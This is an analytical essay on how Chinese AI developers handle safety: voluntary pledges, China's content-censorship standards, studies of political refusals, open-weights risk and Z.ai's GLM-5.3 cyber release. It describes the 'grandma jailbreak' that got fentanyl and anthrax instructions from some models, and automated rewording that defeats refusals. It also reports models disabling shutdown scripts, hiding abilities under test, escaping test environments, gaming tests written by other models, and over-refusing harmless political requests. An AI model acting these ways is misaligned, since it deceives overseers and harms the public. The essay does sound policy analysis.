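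The China Media Project objects that the two sides use the same words for different things. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to a national standard that lists violations of "core socialist values" first among safety risks. Under that standard, red-teaming includes checking whether a model gives politically acceptable answers. The project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and described the government's work for ethnic minorities instead. Alibaba's named some programmes but also promoted official ones.

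Singer and the China Media Project could both be right, since a company can copy the Seoul promise to red-team its models and then test them mainly for political mistakes. CAICT's reference to the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks supports Singer's view, because those documents don't concern socialist values. But companies must meet the standard to launch a model in China, while the pledge is voluntary. A company with one small team of testers will do the compulsory work first, regardless of what its leaders understood by "safety" when they signed the pledge.

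However, helping to write the standard is weak evidence of what a company believes. Its models have to pass the government's tests, so it has a reason to want a say in them even if it worries about biological weapons.

In another article, the China Media Project argues that national strategy takes priority over safety when the two conflict. Its main example is open release, which lets malicious users download a model without any checks. The project says Chinese companies and industry associations have long known about this problem and seemed to be working on solutions from early 2025, but had offered no concrete fix by the end of the year. A fix would probably make the models less accessible, and China's leaders have treated open source as a national strategy since 2021, so the project considered a reversal impossible.

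The lack of a fix is weak evidence about priorities, because nobody has a durable safeguard for open weights. Later events also count against the prediction. By July 2026, Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open models, and Alibaba later kept the more powerful version of its flagship model closed. The government may have cared more about national advantage than safety, which would still fit the project's larger claim. But openness is evidently a less fixed policy than it looked in 2025.

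### Signing and behaving

Signing a voluntary pledge requires very little of a company, and refusing may be riskier than signing when the organiser belongs to a government ministry, as CAICT does. As a hypothetical example, if nine in ten companies that take safety seriously would sign, and eight in ten of those that don't, then learning that a company signed would multiply the odds that it takes safety seriously by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1.

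A company's signature on a pledge is better evidence of what it had heard of than of what it did. DeepSeek promised to red-team its models before release, and about four weeks later it released R1. It probably hadn't tested R1 against jailbreaks by then, but the company knew about such testing, because somebody there had just agreed that it was necessary. DeepSeek may have been too busy, or the people who signed may not have told the people who built R1.

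The China Media Project's jailbreak tests in late 2025 show how little the pledge guaranteed. The project used the "grandma jailbreak", in which the user asks for dangerous information in the form of a grandmother's bedtime story. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave the project instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives. OpenAI had blocked the same trick long before and closed the project's accounts after a single attempt. Both Chinese companies had signed the pledge a year earlier, and the trick was about three years old, so it is hard to believe that neither had come across it. The project also tested DeepSeek's own website, where the company's filter was presumably running, and wasn't reassured by the results.

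Moonshot, which signed neither pledge, provides a rough comparison. Its Kimi K3 showed little resistance to offensive hacking tasks, as did models from the signatories Z.ai and DeepSeek. Moonshot later reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it still had not signed either pledge.

Western companies have a mixed record too. AI Frontiers calls global compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy. Eighteen months after the summit, the Future of Life Institute listed OpenAI as still implementing its framework and could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got with theirs. It listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, but xAI failed the institute's 2026 index, as did Mistral, another signatory. Z.ai, also a signatory, did no better on the index than Alibaba, which had not signed.

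Sources disagree about whether Z.ai kept its Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them, but according to the Future of Life Institute's table from that November, Z.ai had published a framework and was implementing it. Z.ai may have published the framework between the two assessments, or AI Frontiers may have expected more than a document. Either way, Z.ai had agreed in May 2024 to assess severe risks before releasing a frontier model, so it knew such assessments were expected when it released GLM-5.2 two years later without publishing results on its safeguards. That makes it harder to excuse than a company that signed only the Chinese pledge.

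### Leaders on catastrophic risk

Tang Jie has said more about loss of control than Liang has. He focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Liang also hopes for this. In September 2026 Tang announced that a small Z.ai model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had spent two weeks optimising the software that runs it and had tripled how much work the system could handle. He said Z.ai was still far from full self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop already exists".

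Tang also said that people in this loop set the goals, build the environment that gives the model feedback, and review every high-risk change, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). This oversight is a safeguard against loss of control, and a sensible one for software that people can test. Its value depends on who decides which changes are high-risk, and on whether the reviewers still understand what they are approving.

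Z.ai's plans would make that harder. It had raised 33.5 billion yuan the week before and earmarked 60% of it, about 20 billion, for self-improvement. Each GLM model is to train in an environment that the previous one built. Models will generate and filter much of the training data, while people check samples, and agents will write their own tests of whether a task was done correctly. If a model learns to pass a faulty test that another model wrote, a sample check might easily miss it.

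Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was warning that self-improving systems create new risks for human oversight. Tang has also said that international cooperation will be necessary to keep the technology safe for the whole world, which Thorbecke (2026) takes as a hopeful sign in *The AI arms race has a new front*. So Tang regards the danger as real and is pressing ahead anyway, as are several American lab leaders. That looks much more like choice than ignorance. But his warnings concern future systems, so they are little help in explaining why GLM-5.2 answered so many biology questions.

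Other leaders sound less worried. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling self-improvement "a very plain idea". Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in September 2025 that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would probably still fall short in many others. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, was too vague for a precise timeline (The Standard, *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*).

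These remarks fit jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AI that matches people but not yet in AI that far exceeds them. DeepSeek's Chen Deli, who expects AI to overtake people, is a partial exception. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close can in good faith put off preparing for it. But that doubt is no reason to neglect misuse, because a model can help someone make a nerve agent without being superintelligent.

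Alibaba's researchers have also worked on the long-term problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In January 2025, a team at the company's DAMO Academy published a method in which two strong models debate a question and a weaker model learns from the debate how to give them better feedback. People at Alibaba therefore knew about the control problem and thought it worth studying, whether or not the Qwen team used their work.

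The claim that American rivals exaggerate the danger comes mainly from the Chinese state and its media. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (SCSP, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). The state-run Global Times, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), accused American companies of trying to protect their market dominance. It pointed out that they were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. This is a fair reason to question their motives, but their warnings could be true even if they profit from them.

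Confidence that the state could stop a rogue AI is another reason for doubt. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. That could work for a service running in China, but it would not stop a copy of GLM or Qwen on a server abroad, so developers who release open weights have the least reason to rely on it.

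Tang's warnings in November came after the foreign ministry's dismissal, which makes it less likely that he was just repeating the official line. But he wasn't defying the government, because its latest safety framework, from September, covers loss of control, and he asked for cooperation rather than a slowdown.

None of these leaders says outright that falling behind is worse than a catastrophe. The closest evidence of that view is Z.ai's budget, which includes about 20 billion yuan for self-improvement but no published figure for safeguards. This evidence is only suggestive, since some of the self-improvement money could also pay for human review and testing.

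### The case for openness

Tang has also defended open access as a safety measure. In an internal memo that Bloomberg reviewed in July 2026, he wrote that frontier AI should not belong to a select few, and that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Popa (2026) notes in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that this reverses the usual argument about security, and that the memo came just as Beijing was considering restrictions on open models.

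One good argument for openness is that outsiders can examine an open model for as long as they like, without the developer's permission. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines because Z.ai had published the weights. Openness also reduces the danger that a few companies or governments will control a very powerful technology. Liang's comments about monopoly suggest that he fears this too.

The comparison with ordinary open-source software fails when someone finds a flaw. When a volunteer finds a security flaw in a web browser, the developers release a fix and most users install it. An AI developer can fix its next model, but a criminal who has downloaded the old one has no reason to replace it. Broad participation helps people discover that a model gives dangerous biology advice, but it doesn't stop downloaded copies from giving that advice. Tang's argument is therefore much stronger on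 concentrated power than on misuse.

Tang wrote the memo for his own staff, so it is probably better evidence of his beliefs than a speech. But it also suited Z.ai's business, which had gained much attention from the open release of GLM-5.2 a few weeks earlier. If he meant it, Z.ai's weak safeguards on downloaded copies reflect a considered view that openness is worth the risk. Z.ai's later decision to release GLM-5.3 in stages suggests that Tang, or someone around him, accepts that some barriers are useful.

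### The case for helpfulness

Researchers have argued more explicitly than company leaders that models should refuse less. DeepSeek's researchers, for instance, gave safe answers higher scores than refusals, which don't help a chemistry student with a legitimate question.

Two Chinese studies from early 2025, which Concordia AI summarises, tried to reduce needless refusals without giving up safeguards. In *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs*, researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected legitimate and harmful requests for help with making chemicals, then trained a model to prefer the better of two answers to each. They reported that the model outperformed leading models at staying safe while remaining useful.

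The other study, *X-Boundary*, came mainly from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. A language model turns every request into a list of numbers before it answers, and harmful and harmless requests can end up with similar lists. The researchers trained the model to make these lists more distinct. It became better at resisting jailbreaks spread over a conversation, refused fewer harmless requests, and kept its general abilities.

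These results weaken the excuse that a helpful model must be unsafe. A developer that wants to avoid needless refusals can train its model to distinguish a student's question from a poisoner's, at least when the wording reveals harmful intent. The methods were public months before DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, although techniques that work in a university experiment may need a lot of adaptation for a much larger model.

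Safeguards trained into a model help less when honest and malicious users ask for exactly the same thing. A security tester and a criminal may both want a working exploit for the same browser flaw, and training can't teach the model to tell them apart if their requests are identical. A company that runs its own service can ask for proof of identity and give more help to users it has checked. Once it publishes the weights, it can't check anyone, so it has to decide whether the model will help both the tester and the criminal or neither.

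## Which safeguards Chinese law requires and developers build

Chinese law largely determines what AI models refuse to discuss on political subjects, so developers have little say. Their ability to block discussion of the Tiananmen massacre is weaker evidence than it seems that they could also block discussion of nerve agents and have deliberately chosen not to. This is partly because of what Chinese regulators test and partly because political censorship is an easier problem. Still, the evidence comes from what companies have built, which is harder to fake than a pledge.

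### How a chatbot gets approved

The basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, summarise them. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as any popular chatbot could, the company has to take these steps:

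1. Make sure that its training data are lawful.
2. Assess the safety of the service before the public can use it.
3. File its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.
4. Screen for illegal content, and retrain the model if some gets through.

The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024. It also audits models, focusing strongly on how they handle politically sensitive questions. During a CAC campaign from April to July 2025, the security company 360 and others improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. Companies that break the rules face penalties under several laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

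The Interim Measures do not specify how well a model has to perform. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, filled this gap in February 2024 with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, usually cited as TC260-003. The document set a clear standard for the safety assessment, according to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standardisation.

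Its successor is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, means it is recommended, not compulsory. But it is meant to support registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting approved.

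### What the model has to pass

The national standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

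The company writes its own test questions about these risks and updates them at least once a month. The assessors then draw a random sample.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 on the 17 socialist-values and discrimination risks | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
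| Questions the model should answer | 500 on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company can't pass by adding a good filter to a badly trained model. It still needs a filter, because it has to screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content. For this it keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week.

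The limit on refusals keeps companies from simply making the model refuse every question about China. Under the standard, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or fishing for illegal content, and answer all others. A question about growing bacteria that reads like a textbook exercise doesn't obviously fit either category, so Chinese regulation pushes developers to have their models answer questions like this.

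### What the tests miss

The 31 risks don't include help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or loss of human control. A company could test for weapons under headings such as terrorism, danger to people's health or "other content prohibited by laws", but it wouldn't fail for leaving weapons out. It would have room for such questions, because the minimums for the separate risks add up to 1,130 and it can distribute the other 870 questions in its bank as it likes.

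Adding weapons to the list might not help much either, because the pass marks apply to all the risks together. Suppose a company wrote the minimum of 20 refusal questions on one risk, in a bank of 500. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96% and pass, which may be tolerable if the risk is regional insults but not if it is pathogens.

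The standard requires companies to monitor inputs for injection attacks, the technique used to hijack AI agents, but assessors check this by reviewing the company's documents and logs. They don't test whether the model obeys an instruction planted in an email.

DeepSeek, which helped draft the standard, seems to have used a similar list for its own tests of R1. Its in-house test had 20 questions per subject, the standard's minimum for a refusal bank. Both lists name eight kinds of discrimination, though not necessarily the same eight, and neither names biological weapons. This could be a coincidence, but a company that had just built a test for the regulator would naturally reuse it. DeepSeek also tested for help with hacking and drugs, which the standard doesn't list, so it did somewhat more than the law required.

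### Whether the rules cover downloads

The standard applies to organisations and individuals that provide a service to the public, through a chat window or an interface for other software. A company that only posts its weights online provides no such service, so the standard doesn't appear to cover it. The approval requirement in Article 17 of the Interim Measures also concerns companies that offer services to the public, although Pan and Xu describe the Measures as requiring approval for every Chinese model before release.

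This matters less in practice because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai also run chatbots. If a company uses the same model for its chatbot and its download, the download includes whatever training the model needed to pass.

The standard covers models that run on a phone or another device. The company must build in a keyword check and update it whenever the device connects to the network. It can't do that for a stranger's copy of the weights, and the standard doesn't require it to.

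### Labels, minors and companions

Companies must also label AI-generated content, such as images and videos. The labelling standards were in effect by October 2025, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). A service suitable for minors must let guardians limit minors' time on it, and it may not sell minors things they are too young to buy. Companies must keep minors off services that are unsuitable for them.

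The national standard has no separate test for companion chatbots, although its category for danger to a person's mental health could cover a question about emotional harm. Since 2025, the government's wider safety framework has included a warning that people may become emotionally dependent on human-like AI.

Implementing these rules took work, but none of it makes a model less useful to a hacker. A Chinese company can therefore spend a lot on what its government calls AI safety without changing its models' results on American safety tests.

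### How much Chinese models censor

In a study in the peer-reviewed journal PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

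In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%. ChatGLM, an early Z.ai model, refused 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Some Chinese answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general weakness in Chinese models can't explain most of the gap on more sensitive ones. The law is a better explanation. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before the Interim Measures took effect, censored least. But it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

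*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a more precise method. It took requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to help with the same petition in China.

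The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests that involved mobilising people, compared with 33% of those that involved only expressing one's views. The difference was about as large when the activity supported the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together.

Chinese law may not explain all of this difference. American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, although their developers don't answer to the CAC. The difference was larger for the Chinese models, at 62 percentage points.

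A refusal isn't always censorship, either. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. But across all the models, some of the refusals it counted were responses stating a lack of knowledge about the person. The place-name experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowledge of any person.

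### Filters and trained refusals

Companies use both kinds of safeguard for political censorship. *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Nancy Yu's early comparison of models from four Chinese developers, describes companies training models to give acceptable answers and adding a keyword filter on their own services. Yu put the same questions to copies of the models on Hugging Face and to the official Chinese services. Alibaba's model defended the right to mock national leaders on Hugging Face, but on the Chinese platform it said that this depends on the type of government. DeepSeek's model followed the official line in both places, which suggests that DeepSeek trained it to.

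R1 has both too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters in DeepSeek's official app interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as Taiwan. The model itself also omits sensitive material from its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. On nearly every topic, relevant words appeared much more often in the reasoning than in the answer.

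*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to V3, which shares a base model with R1. V3 ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, outside DeepSeek's own service. It evaded 12.9% of the prompts with stock praise of China and refused another 0.5%. In DeepSeek's own tests, however, R1 was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than V3.

R1's later training may have made it stricter about politics and easier to jailbreak. If so, this is some of the best evidence that DeepSeek watched more closely for political failures than for jailbreaks. But the researchers chose the political prompts because R1 censors them, so R1 was bound to look stricter than V3, which may well censor other prompts that R1 answers. Settling this would require choosing the prompts before testing either model.

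The regulator's pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so DeepSeek has to build political training into the model for its Chinese chatbot, and the open weights come with the same training. Its presence there doesn't show that DeepSeek cares more about what foreign users read than about what they build. Users can also remove the training, as independent groups have done by editing R1's weights so that it answers political questions, with little loss of ability.

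### What censorship reveals about other safeguards

To meet the standard, a company needs staff to write and review safety examples and monitor the service, software to classify dangerous content, and a routine for retesting the model after each important update. A developer with all this can't plausibly claim that it doesn't know how to test a model or train it to refuse. Yu notes that even before R1, DeepSeek had twenty people writing safety tests, who varied the wording of their questions so that users couldn't trick the model into unsafe answers. This makes it harder to believe that DeepSeek didn't know about jailbreaks in January 2025.

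Lack of means doesn't explain much here either, at least for plainly dangerous questions. If the standard's minimum for political risks applied to one more risk, the company would need 50 more questions for the test of safe answers and 20 more for the refusal bank. An outside biologist could probably write those 70 questions in a few days. Training the model on the subject would take longer, and someone would have to check that it still helped students, but the company already has a procedure for both.

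A keyword filter works fairly well when the forbidden subject has its own names and dates, but other safeguards need more than a longer list of keywords. The words in a dangerous biology question also appear in ordinary coursework, so a filter would either block students or let through someone planning a poisoning. Requests for software exploits raise the same problem.

Topic refusals help even less with agents. In a hijacking, the planted instruction may be only to forward a code, which involves no forbidden subject for the model to recognise. When a model disables its own shutdown script, the user hasn't asked for anything improper. A company could therefore be excellent at political censorship without knowing how to prevent either failure.

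Political refusals are also easy to bypass. Liu and colleagues gave models 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics and used an automated program to reword the ones a model refused. The Chinese models then complied with 74.5% of the English requests they had refused. These results are preliminary, but if companies can't make refusals hold up even on politics, where their regulator audits them, then a weak defence against jailbreaks on other subjects is poor evidence of indifference.

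The refusals may be fragile because Chinese developers don't know how to make them hold, although Claude and Gemini resisted rewording much better, so other developers do know how. Or Chinese developers may train their models to pass the standard's test. That test uses a bank of questions and doesn't require assessors to try jailbreaks, so a company could pass with a model that stops refusing as soon as the user rephrases. The second explanation seems more likely to me for companies as capable as these, but the study doesn't distinguish between them.

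It is also less certain than commonly assumed that Chinese models are strict on politics and lax on everything else. Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests, such as helping to rig an election, with non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The difference between the refusal rates for political and non-political requests was 18 percentage points higher for the Chinese models than for the American ones. Randomly dividing the eight models into two groups of four would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the gap disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, although no rule on the standard's list mentions hacking.

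The models' overcaution on politics fits legal compliance better. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four models recognised 95% as involving no mobilisation. So the models could tell criticism from organising, but their training made them refuse much of both. A company has good reason to train a model this way if one forbidden answer may bring an audit while a needless refusal does it little harm.

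This evidence suggests that Chinese developers build the safeguards the law requires, rather than that they are generally unable to build safeguards. It doesn't show why a company stopped at the regulator's list. The company may never have tested its model on pathogens, or it may have seen the results and not minded them.

### The government's safety framework

Chinese officials know about the dangers that the compulsory tests leave out. Every September since 2024, TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance, and each version has covered severe risks more fully than the last.

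TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* already mentioned loss of control in 2024. The framework said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This scenario was remote and had little to do with the chatbots of the time.

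Version 2.0, released in September 2025, came closer to addressing the concerns of American testers. Sheehan and Singer report that it warned of terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and asked developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. It was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights, including criminals using open models to train malicious ones. Its remedy for open models was a vague call for developers to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another.

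Alibaba contributed to version 2.0 of the framework, so somebody at the company knew by then that regulators considered weapons misuse a real danger. Other developers could read the framework in Chinese. By the time GLM-5.2 came out nine months later, any large developer probably knew that people worried about AI and pathogens, though it may not have known how its own model behaved.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's announcement, lists companies as well as research institutes among its contributors. The framework describes loss of control partly as something that has begun to happen, citing reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. One of its five principles is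 that AI must always remain under human control.

It also acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open models, and that the developer can't repair every copy. In a discussion reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), state television's interviewer said that version 3.0 also prohibits certain acts by people who download and use open models. Such prohibitions put part of the responsibility on users.

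Yet the same document calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, so a company reading it for guidance on what the government wants most could reasonably conclude that it shouldn't delay a release for long.

### Which rules bind companies

The rules that bind companies are mostly about content, and the documents that deal with severe dangers are mostly advice.

| Rules | Main subject | Force |
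|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Political and other illegal content | Binding, with penalties |
| National standard, 2025 | 31 risks, mainly in content | Recommended, but supports registration |
| Labelling standards | Marking AI-generated content | In effect |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Stopping and correcting improper behaviour | Official guidelines |
| Safety frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | Nearly all risks, including weapons and loss of control | Not binding |
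| General AI law | Not yet settled | Under study |

The agent guidelines, which the CAC issued jointly with other bodies, are the closest thing to a rule about loss of control. Under them, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and should leave the final decision to users. The requirement to get better is hard to enforce without a test, because a company could point to almost any improvement.

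Version 3.0 of the framework isn't binding, but in an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company. Companies that depend on the CAC's approval may follow the framework's advice before it becomes binding.

But regulators have done little to check whether safeguards work. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that routine professional testing of models' guardrails was still missing and urgently needed, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). If the regulator doesn't test safeguards regularly, a company that only wants to comply has little reason to find out whether its own work.

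Advice can quickly become a requirement in China. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and that the labelling standards followed within the year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. China could introduce a compulsory test for weapons or cyberattacks the same way, without a new law.

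The law will probably take longer. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. Until a law or a standard adds the missing dangers, a developer can pass every required test without asking its model about a pathogen. The measures some companies took in autumn 2026 are therefore better evidence of their motives than anything they built for registration.

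## What changed in 2026 as models grew more capable

Between August and the end of November 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Tencent all took safety measures that no binding Chinese rule required. Models became much better at hacking within a few months that year, so we can see which safeguards followed and how quickly. It is harder to tell why the developers added them, because foreign governments, Beijing and customers were all giving them reasons to change at the same time.

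### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software with almost no conditions. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, the company advertised "technical access without borders". The slogan was good marketing because the US government had restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models one day earlier, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out. Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards, and CAISI reported in July that the model never refused its exploit tasks.

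Z.ai was much more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it announced on August 14. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability developed "faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

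| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Anthropic's Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a full exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Fable 5) |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Tasks solved, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Z.ai published all these figures itself. The 54.4% ExploitBench score is an average over 41 tasks of how far GLM-5.3 got, not the share of flaws it fully exploited. A step counts if the model managed it in any of three revisions of the task. The ExploitGym comparison may also mix results from different testers. *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian technology company noze, points out that Z.ai lists only three models that it ran on that test itself. GLM-5.2 isn't among them.

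Z.ai chose to make GLM-5.3 better at security work but didn't know how far the improvement would spread. Axios reports that the company trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai wanted a model that was better at discovering flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them. The two skills are closely related because the usual way to confirm a flaw is to trigger it.

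### What two weeks of review achieved

Z.ai announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights on August 28. Li Zixuan, who heads the Z.ai brand, said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cyber abilities, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). noze dates the release to August 25, which would make the delay eleven days.

The model card has pages of notes on benchmarks but no results from the review. It omits the refusal rates from before and after, the attacks Z.ai tried, and what its security partners found. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two-week delay achieved. He thinks it matters more that a company known for quick releases postponed one at all.

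A few early users complained that GLM-5.3 refused more than GLM-5.2, which could mean Z.ai had added refusal training. But they also thought its refusals sounded like Claude's, and one complained that the model called itself Claude. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 partly on text written by Claude, the model could have picked up Claude's refusals without anybody at Z.ai intending it. There are too few complaints to tell which explanation is right, but Z.ai could settle the question by publishing the model's refusal rates before and after the review.

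Z.ai also set the release date before finishing the review, so it evidently didn't expect the review to stop the release. It hasn't said what result would have stopped it.

The delay applied only to the weights. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). This makes sense, because Z.ai's own service has system-level safeguards. But some gap between the service and the weights was already normal. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI, so Z.ai's two-week delay was only slightly longer.

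The delay may have helped even if Z.ai didn't change the model. During those two weeks, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects. If maintainers fix a flaw before Z.ai releases the weights, an attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 can't exploit that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. But two weeks is a short time to write fixes, and many users install updates late.

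After that, Z.ai has no control over what people do with the model, as the company acknowledged. Within days, other developers had posted compressed copies, the smallest 217 GB. Cornelißen argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware could already afford a subscription to a commercial model. He also notes that no provider can block a model that someone runs at home. Having a model that can't be blocked is probably worth more to a serious attacker than the price of a subscription.

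### Who needs a security review under the licence

GLM-5.3 came with a new licence, which noze describes in detail. It follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it meets both of these criteria:

- It sells access to models in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data.
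- It and its affiliates took in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months.

Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. The condition doesn't apply to a company that builds GLM-5.3 into a particular product feature, or to one that only forwards requests to a copy someone else hosts. In practice, it affects the largest cloud companies and hardly anyone else.

Starting with big cloud companies has a safety rationale, because one company may run the model for thousands of customers and can filter all their requests. DeepSeek merely advised R1's hosts to do such filtering. But a criminal who runs a private copy needs no review, and neither does a small hosting company that never checks its customers. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence. It released the weights as soon as it confirmed the model was its own, according to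 TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). By September 2, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, so the review condition covered less than a fifth of the two models' combined downloads.

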